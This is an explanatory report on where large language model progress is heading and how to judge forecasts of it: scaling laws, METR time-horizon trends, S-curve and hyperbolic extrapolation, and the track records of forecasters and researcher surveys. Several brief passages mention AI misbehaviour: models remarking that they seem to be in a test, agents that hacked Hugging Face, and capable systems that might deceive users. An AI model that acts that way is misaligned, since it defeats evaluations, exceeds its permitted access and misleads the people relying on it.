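# Where AI progress is heading, and how long it will take to find out

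## What would count as knowing how LLM progress turned out?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. LLMs have improved quickly since about 2020, and informed people still disagree about where this progress will lead. Some expect it to level off, some expect it to continue at roughly its recent pace, and some think LLMs will soon help build far stronger successors.

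Part of this disagreement is about the evidence, and part is about what counts as fast progress. Someone looking back from 2035 might say that AI progress "turned out fast" because the systems could do almost any intellectual job, or because the economy had changed beyond recognition, and either could happen without the other.

### How developers make an LLM

In pre-training, developers gather an enormous amount of text from books, web pages and computer code, and set a program to predict each next fragment of a word from the text before it. An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the model's billions or trillions of numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. The model's abilities come from these adjustments rather than from engineers writing them in, which is why people say AI systems are "grown, not built". *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) explains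 the saying by comparing an LLM with a smartphone. Engineers understand each component of the phone and how the components fit together, but they don't understand an LLM in this way.

Pre-training uses vast amounts of compute, meaning processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020, and at DeepMind in 2022, found that as compute and data grow, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the error by about the same percentage. The field now calls these relationships scaling laws. They let a company estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count scaling laws among the inputs to AI forecasts that have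 real predictive value. But no known formula converts a given prediction error into the ability to repair a program or run a warehouse, and much of the argument about the future is about how the two are related.

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. According to Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model r1 by giving an existing model many hard problems and training it to do more of whatever it did when it got the answer right and less of what it did when it got the answer wrong. This method needs a way to check answers, and computers can check programs and many mathematical results automatically. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, the podcast host Wiblin reported a common observation that the density of such feedback is the best single predictor of where AI advances fastest.

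An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, instead of producing one reply. Small error rates matter when a task has many steps. If an agent must get a hundred steps right, a 99% success rate on each step gives it a 37% chance of finishing, and a 99.9% rate gives it about 90%. Wiblin uses this to explain why coding agents suddenly became useful in December 2025. He knew of no new invention behind the change. In his view, more compute and data had lowered the error rate at each step enough that programmers saved time by delegating. CFG, a European think tank, attributes the wider boom to four trends that reinforce one another: better hardware, more efficient algorithms and use of data, rising investment, and new training methods.

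### What leading systems can do in December 2026

Over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and near-simultaneous proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists both, but notes that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results.

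The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled about every four months since mid-2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's set. The models did badly on some of the open-ended ones. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

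### Four outcomes and their dates

Knowing how LLM progress turned out would mean answering four questions: how capable the systems become, whether they speed up their own development, how much they change the economy, and whether they behave as people want. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. A model could match the best human researchers and still change the economy slowly, because hospitals, courts and factories take years to reorganise. It could raise productivity everywhere and add little to the pace of AI research, if that research depends mainly on scarce chips. And a very capable system might serve its users faithfully or deceive them.

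Forecasts often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI usually means AI that can do most economically valuable thinking work at or above human level, though definitions vary. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often run together:

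- **Capability existence:** some system first has the ability, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** widely used products and workflows include it.
- **Societal transformation:** AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

The gaps between stages can be long. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before manufacturing as a whole showed productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so AI may not repeat that delay. But computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when the economy will change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

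The stages let us date capability and economic change separately. Self-acceleration would probably appear early and out of public view, since a developer can use a new model for its own research before any customer has it. Behaviour does not fit the sequence, because a serious failure could come at any stage, and good conduct by one model does not settle how the next, more capable one will behave.

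### Levelling off, steady improvement, acceleration

If progress levels off, the LLMs of the early 2030s will be cheaper and faster than those of 2026 and built into many more products, but not much more capable. This could happen because developers run short of data, chips or money, or because the present design reaches its limits. Even then, firms would have years of work ahead to make use of systems as capable as those of December 2026.

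Steady improvement means that capabilities keep growing at about the rate of recent years. The phrase understates how much would change. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. A trend that looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore take a model from a day's work to several months' work before a typical corporate plan ends.

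In the acceleration case, AI does so much of AI research that each generation of models arrives sooner than the last. The extreme version is an intelligence explosion, a term from the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. There are also milder versions. Wiblin notes that a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its pace of progress, because experiments would still have to wait for compute, or might speed it up ten or twenty times.

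### What a forecast states

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A single probability forecast like this is hard to grade, since a 35% event happens about one time in three. Graders need many forecasts to check whether the events that someone called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time, and AGI's arrival can't provide enough outcomes for that check because it will happen at most once.

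A median forecast is the date that a forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late. It may not be the most likely year, and it doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Two people with a median of 2035 ought to prepare quite differently if one thinks anything outside 2032 to 2038 is very unlikely and the other spreads the chances from 2027 to 2070.

These dates depend heavily on definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", 69 years later. Even specialists can use these terms inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as systems that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

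Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), reports that an expert panel called LEAP defines AGI as AI that beats experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast is 2050. Lifland and colleagues think AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks may well come before 2028, though their definition seems at least as demanding. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results, which may explain some of the gap, but the rest seems to be a real disagreement about what will happen.

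After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Naming a test would not fully settle the matter, because a model's score can depend on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

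### Two statements of the uncertainty from 2025

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave her talk in May 2025 for people worn down by contradictory AI news. She considered discussing AGI dates unproductive, so she set out three technical debates instead.

She compared technology to a tree and asked whether the branch that produced GPT would keep bearing fruit or whether researchers would have to climb back down and try another. She observed, in favour of the current approach, that ten to fifteen years of progress had come from small and medium-sized improvements, without a great breakthrough, and that researchers inside the companies believed they had several new things to scale, such as training in reasoning. Her reasons for doubt were invented facts, overconfidence, low reliability on the most sophisticated tasks and slowing returns from pre-training. She also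 stressed that LLMs absorb material during training and can use whatever is in front of them during a task, but had no good way to improve over months on the job as an employee does.

Her next debate was about how much AI can improve AI. Google had used its own models to speed up the training of a Gemini model by about 1%. In informal interviews with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, junior researchers and engineers said AI made them 10 to 150% more productive, and senior ones said 2 to 30%. Toner had doubts because even when AI wrote the code, people still had to check it for errors, choose promising research directions and run experiments in the real world. She did not claim to know which of these tasks AI would eventually take over.

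The last debate on Toner's list was whether future AI will still be a tool. She thought it very reasonable to start by assuming it will, since nearly all AI in 2025 worked that way, and if that continues, what matters most is who uses the system and for what. But some models had begun to produce text saying they seemed to be in a test, which could make the test useless, and companies had strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue broad goals with little review. She suggested a middle position, that AI might come to resemble a market or a bureaucracy, which has no mind but still keeps pushing towards some outcome. Toner left effects on society aside, so her list covers capability, self-acceleration and behaviour but not the economy.

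Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, had published his essay two months earlier. He wrote that he would not be surprised if, within three to five years, LLMs surpassed human experts at most or all economically useful thinking tasks, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in between, but argued that nobody had grounds to rule out either extreme.

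He argued against confident sceptics by citing his own record. He had regarded LLMs as toys until about 2021, and they had since passed every limit he had predicted for them. No law explains why LLMs must stop improving in the way that physics explains why a taller tower will never reach the moon. He asked sceptics to name in advance a specific thing that LLMs would never do. He offered his own candidates, and the one he found hardest to dismiss was that LLMs cannot generate new knowledge.

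Carlini offered the American space programme as a caution to confident optimists. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four, and an observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected bases on the moon. Then the share halved and never recovered. LLM progress also relied on spending that grew very fast, and investors could lose patience. Carlini still suspected that some fundamental obstacle lay ahead, though he had no idea what it was.

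He named signs to watch for. If LLMs were going to drive their own improvement, researchers should show within a year or two how to train new models on the outputs of current ones. A plateau would bring more models like GPT-4.5, which cost far more than its predecessor and performed only slightly better, and perhaps a shortage of funding.

### What has happened since

Most of the evidence since then counts against an early plateau. Wiblin cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into a single score. Progress on it has been two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, though other ways of analysing the data show a smaller change. Coding agents became useful even though no one had visibly solved the problem of learning on the job, so that gap mattered less than many people had supposed, at least for programming. In July 2026 Wiblin was still a little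 surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. By the end of November it had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and had passed Carlini's line about new knowledge as it had the others. But mathematical proofs are easy to check, and Wiblin could find no good public evidence on how far training on checkable problems improves work that can't be scored automatically.

The picture has changed more on self-improvement. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It also estimated that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). This goes well beyond the sign Carlini had asked for, and it led Lifland and colleagues to forecast that AI able to replace a company's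 whole research staff will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

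Toner's question about tools has also become less abstract. Soon after Wiblin recorded his July review, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is too early to judge Carlini's two extremes, because his three to five years end between March 2028 and March 2030.

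## Why does the record so far fit several different futures?

Carlini could take both a plateau and very fast growth seriously because the curves that lead to them look nearly alike in their early years. Three shapes come up again and again in arguments about AI progress:

- **Exponential:** y = A·e^(rt). The quantity y grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time t, so its doubling time never changes.
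- **Logistic:** y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))). Growth starts out exponential, then slows as y nears a ceiling K. The curve passes half of K at time m. It traces an S on an ordinary chart, and people also call it a sigmoid.
- **Hyperbolic:** y = A·T / (T − t). This is the standard faster-than-exponential curve. The growth rate rises with y itself, and the formula reaches infinity at time T.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains how AI might follow any of several futures. If each gain in capability takes exponentially more compute, progress will be slow even while compute grows exponentially. If capability grows in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially too. If AI helps with AI research, the feedback could make growth hyperbolic for a time, though in finite systems friction usually slows growth long before it approaches infinity,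 producing an S-shaped curve.

### How long a slowdown can stay hidden

If progress is logistic, it follows the curve K·u / (1 + u), where K is the ceiling and u = e^(r(t − m)) is tiny early on and equals 1 at the midpoint, m. While u is tiny, the curve is almost exactly K·u, the plain exponential an observer would draw through the early data. The true curve is that exponential divided by 1 + u. The fraction of the ceiling reached so far, f, is u / (1 + u), so 1 − f is 1 / (1 + u). The true curve therefore equals the early exponential multiplied by 1 − f.

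The growth rate shrinks by the same factor. For a trend that began with a four-month doubling time, this gives:

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the early exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 100-fold |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 10-fold |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 4-fold |
| 50% | 50%, or one doubling | 8 months | 2-fold |
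| 90% | 90%, or 3.3 doublings | 40 months | 1.1-fold |

At this pace, a logistic curve takes about 13 months to get from 10% of its ceiling to half of it. For most of that time, its shortfall from an exponential is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical capability estimate. One of the time-horizon measure's creators, writing for METR (2026), put its error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. A logistic curve already halfway to its ceiling would therefore still fall within the error of a single estimate.

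Analysts fit trends to many models, so some of the errors cancel, and they know the pace of growth better than any one model's level. But they don't know it precisely enough to detect the start of a slowdown. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to a separate set of machine-learning problems, finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8. If growth were slowing toward a ceiling and had reached 10% of it, a 4.8-month doubling time would have lengthened to 5.3 months, which is still within that interval. The slowdown would also appear first in the newest models, whose scores are the least certain.

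A coming explosion is just as hard to see, because hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, at first looks much like exponential growth. If the two curves start at the same value and growth rate, the hyperbola is only 0.5% higher than the exponential a tenth of the way to the time when it reaches infinity. It is 21% higher halfway there, and still slightly less than double the exponential three-quarters of the way there.

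### An attempt to find the bend

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that growth had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons METR had measured for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. Their curve fit the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives old and new models similar weight, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a few recent models dominated the result. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that data alone could not rule out either curve.

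METR objects to logistic fits in general. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when an S-curve is fitted using only its left side, small changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

This fit implied a ceiling of roughly five hours or less. A logistic curve past its midpoint has less than one doubling left, and this one passed near OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The next model released after the analysis landed well above the curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026. That same month, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

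Ge and colleagues also offered a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model, with a midpoint in November 2024, and one for training in reasoning, with a midpoint in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update still showed exponential gains on checkable tasks. That counts against the model, though only a few months of data are relevant and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

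The general idea of stacked S-curves still fits the record, and I. J. Good's explosion is not the only alternative to it. When several technologies multiply one another's effects, their growth rates add. As one runs out, the total rate falls unless another takes its place. If all the technologies in a stack had been under way from the start, growth could only slow down on a logarithmic chart. In METR's record, growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the enlarged task set that METR introduced in January 2026, calculated growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold since. Something new had probably joined the stack, and reasoning training is the obvious candidate. The post predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending, but it had not done so by November 2026.

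Progress that depends on a series of new technologies can still stop. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, each reaching its own limit before a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no one had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An observer could not have told from the record's earlier rise which engine would be the last.

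But forecasters also predict the end of trends too early. The same post shows that official projections repeatedly had solar power levelling off while installations went on growing. For a trend that nobody understands, it recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. In one simple version, a trend that is *a* years old has a chance of a / (a + s) of lasting another *s* years. If the scaling of LLMs began in 2019, this formula gives it a 22% chance, as of 2026, of ending within two years.

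That figure depends heavily on the starting date. The present faster pace is only about two and a half years old, and the same formula gives it a 44% chance of ending within two years. Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone who is sure the trend is about to end, but it isn't useful for much else.

### The choice of scale

Whether AI progress looks steady or accelerating depends on what the vertical axis measures. A time horizon that doubles every four months curves steeply upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index looks much more like the straight line. A chart that shows rapid acceleration and one that shows gradual improvement may therefore contain nearly the same information.

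The choice matters more because doublings of the horizon aren't all equally hard, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI, separately from how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people about 2 minutes and tasks that took them 30. Outside that range, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

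Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in the horizon. But their result suggests that part of the trend required little added ability, because models were passing through a range of task lengths in which longer tasks weren't much harder. No one knows whether tasks that take people months include another such range, or one in which difficulty rises unusually fast with length.

### A trend without a finishing line

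Even if we knew the trend exactly, we couldn't predict a date without deciding what level is enough. If growth is exponential, the wait equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in a little over a year, a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 28 months, and ten working years in 41 months.

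Because growth is exponential, setting the threshold ten times too low makes the predicted date only 13 months too early. If the doubling time lengthened to a year, the same mistake would make it more than three years too early.

The original model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or "whether any finite value would".

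A 50% success rate is too low for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. According to the METR author's January note, some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. It is also unclear whether a three-year horizon would describe an AI that could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that needed no feedback. METR's tasks involve no such exchanges with people, so results on them can't show which reading is right.

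The measured time horizon also depends on the test. GPT-5's horizon is 14.5 hours on WeirdML, more than six times METR's figure. The two tests show broadly similar rates of growth, but their projected dates for reaching a horizon of one working month would be roughly a year apart.

Full automation might not correspond to any finite time horizon, because an AI that could do everything people do, however long it took them, would have an infinite one. To become infinite in finite time, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, so the hyperbola is less far-fetched here than it would be for a physical quantity. The METR author accepts this argument but says there is little evidence on how sharply growth would speed up. In the AI Futures model, changing the assumption about this speedup can by itself move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

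Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies work. They set the threshold for an automated coder at an uplift of 20 to 32, and on their central estimates, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the arrival date by less than four months. The main difficulty is the starting point, because estimates of present uplift vary widely. Although the forecasters share a model and discuss the same evidence, their median dates for the automated coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they can, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

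### Do present methods lack something essential?

All these extrapolations assume that larger models and more training will eventually be enough. In 2025 many sceptics disagreed because they thought that LLMs lacked some ingredient of general intelligence, and that scaling would refine their existing abilities without supplying it.

One candidate was learning on the job, which Toner had also singled out. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before releasing it, so it gains no lasting skill from its work. Another was judgment. Sceptics expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for tasks that a computer can check, but little else. Since most tests are also marked automatically, rising scores would be weak evidence of progress in the rest of intellectual work.

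The third candidate was efficient use of data. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. Self-driving companies worked on the problem for many years with huge amounts of data, and in late 2025 their cars still depended on restricted areas and human support. The argument was that science and management would be even harder than driving, because new situations arise constantly in them.

The usual reply is that people have announced such limits before. Carlini reviewed several in March 2025 and found most of them already partly wrong. One was that LLMs couldn't learn from a handful of examples, but OpenAI's o3 solved puzzles in the ARC-AGI test from fewer than four. Another was that they couldn't do better than their training data, but LLMs trained on chess games between weak players played better than any of those players. A third was that they could reason only a fixed number of steps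 ahead, which stopped being true once developers had them write out their reasoning before answering.

The series of false limits is a good reason to distrust the next confident announcement of one. It doesn't show that no limit exists, since a real one would also come after false ones. The specific claims are more informative, and several have been tested in 2026.

In 2025 a sceptic could fairly say that mathematicians used LLMs as search engines and came up with the ideas themselves. The machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported in November 2026 went well beyond search, although people supplied the initial strategies. Before that proof, Genewein and colleagues had listed other mathematical results by AI, including a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time.

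Agents can also now stay on task through long projects, at least in software, contrary to what sceptics expected. Genewein and colleagues cite the use of AI to translate Bun, a programming tool with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Automatic tests help a great deal in such a project, because the agent can use them to find its mistakes as it works.

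Some sceptics predicted that longer tasks would demand steeply growing amounts of compute, and a weaker form of that claim has not been ruled out. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. Time horizons have recently grown at close to the same rate. If they lengthen only in proportion to effective compute, their growth will slow when compute growth does.

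**Models still have trouble with judgment where success is hard to check**, and nothing in 2026 has changed that. They still failed when METR asked them to design evaluations. The likely reason, given in Newsroom America's summary, is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as with the choice of a new research direction. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test marks it.

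It is less clear whether this gap is permanent or will close with time. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels. Horizons for tasks that require using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At one doubling every four months, that would put them about two years behind. But a test that every design fails gives no rate of improvement to extrapolate. Of the sceptics' claims, the one about this gap seems the most important for judging whether AI can take over research, but it also has the least evidence.

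It is still fair to say that LLMs can't learn on the job, though coding agents became useful without this ability. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten disagree about why developers haven't supplied it. One suspects that the reasons are mostly commercial, because a company that let a model learn from its work would need its own copy of the model and would have to start again whenever the developer replaced the main one. Another replies that a model that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would be useless, because it would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations where an employee needs 5 to 10. Neither offers a way to test these explanations. It is also still unknown whether an AI could hold a senior post for years without learning on the job.

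**Efficient use of data.** GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot cope with anything new. But training still takes far more data than a person ever sees. That may matter little in mathematics or programming, where computers can generate millions of practice problems and one training run improves every copy of a model. It matters more in surgery or industrial maintenance, where experience comes slowly and mistakes do damage.

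A sceptic who shows that AI lacks some ingredient must also show that the job in question requires it and that researchers won't find it in time. Ge and colleagues argue that exponential progress will stop if breakthroughs do. Genewein and colleagues describe a less fragile process, in which most gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small improvements rather than from a few inventions like the transformer, the 2017 design on which LLMs are based. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten add that companies have had little reason to look for other methods while scaling works, and could move far more of their researchers to new ones if scaling stalled. That is plausible, but no one has had to try it yet, and a large research effort doesn't guarantee a discovery by any particular date.

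The two camps can disagree less than they seem to. Some of the sceptics who were surest in 2025 that LLMs would never become AGI still expected researchers to find the missing ideas within 5 to 15 years.

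## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of numerical forecasts of AI progress with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and Todd thinks they did so only slightly.

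Todd is not a neutral scorer. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. But he also graded his own forecasts, and most of the ones he got wrong were too low.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd made his formal forecasts on LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, so it can compare the groups.

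| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
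| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected more progress than most of the panel on the first two, so the typical forecast was further off than his. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon, with a range of about five to nine hours, still looked right in October.

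The miss on FrontierMath is larger than it looks in percentages. Near the top or bottom of a test, it is fairer to compare odds, the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing. Todd's two forecasts imply that the odds would rise about 70-fold between the end of 2026 and 2030. The actual odds rose about 24-fold in the first nine months of 2026.

Todd blames the errors in his forecasts on two mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated gains at low scores. If the odds of success grow by a steady factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a step from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected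 both mistakes by the end of 2025.

His broader claims were more accurate than his numbers. He expected four sources of progress to keep working through 2028, and so far all four have: pre-training, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer about each question, and better software for running them as agents.

Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now. This was easier to predict, since large economies seldom change much in 18 months, but it is evidence against the assumption that such high test scores would quickly affect the economy. In terms of Sarma and colleagues' three stages, forecasters underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve but were about right on how soon it would transform the economy.

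Todd's review makes the record look a little more one-sided than it is because it dates from October 2026, when forecasts for the end of the year could already be shown to be too low but not yet too high. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may have been too optimistic, though the result would still fall within his range. OpenAI's projections also seem to have been too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that the company's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections.

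The misses aren't independent either. The same few models did well at mathematics, programming and long software tasks, and also brought in the revenue. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have missed on every row of the table, so these five misses are much weaker evidence of a general bias than five misses in unrelated fields would be.

### Forecasts from 2020 and 2021

The best-known older forecast is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points. She then projected when someone could afford that much compute, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. Her median was around 2050, and two years later she brought it forward to about 2040.

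Neither date has arrived, so nobody can grade the headline forecast, but the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed has already proved too slow. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, and later estimates put the halving time at under a year. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every year cuts it about 1,000-fold.

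In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on several AI tests for June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and the best model reached 50%. Their forecasts were also too low for a broad test of academic knowledge. But progress was slower than they predicted on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately altered pictures. The large misses were on tests of language models, which were improving for reasons that few people outside the companies developing them then took seriously.

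### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The surveys are the longest systematic record of what AI researchers expect.

The surveys' main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to the blog post *AI Impacts Survey*, the median answer moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023 it jumped to 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of reaching this point by 2027.

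The obvious reason for the 13-year jump is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Part of the jump could also come from having different respondents, since AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023. In either case, researchers barely changed their dates during the six years in which the field went from early neural translation to GPT-3, then changed them a lot after the release of a product that anyone could try.

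The researchers' answers are hard to reconcile. In the 2023 round, their median date for machines outdoing people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of every occupation was 2116 (down from 2164 the year before), 69 years later, even though an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked in both cases what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. More probably, people think of a list of tasks when they hear one question and of a surgeon or a plumber when they hear the other, and never compare the two.

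Even a single median is less exact than it looks. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine thousands of curves, and that both steps involve judgment. Sarma and colleagues add that a change of framing can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years under the same definition. The questions were nearly identical from round to round, so this doesn't explain the jump in 2023, but it is a good reason not to treat 2047 as much different from, say, 2040 or 2055.

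### Mathematics

The least accurate forecast on record is in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

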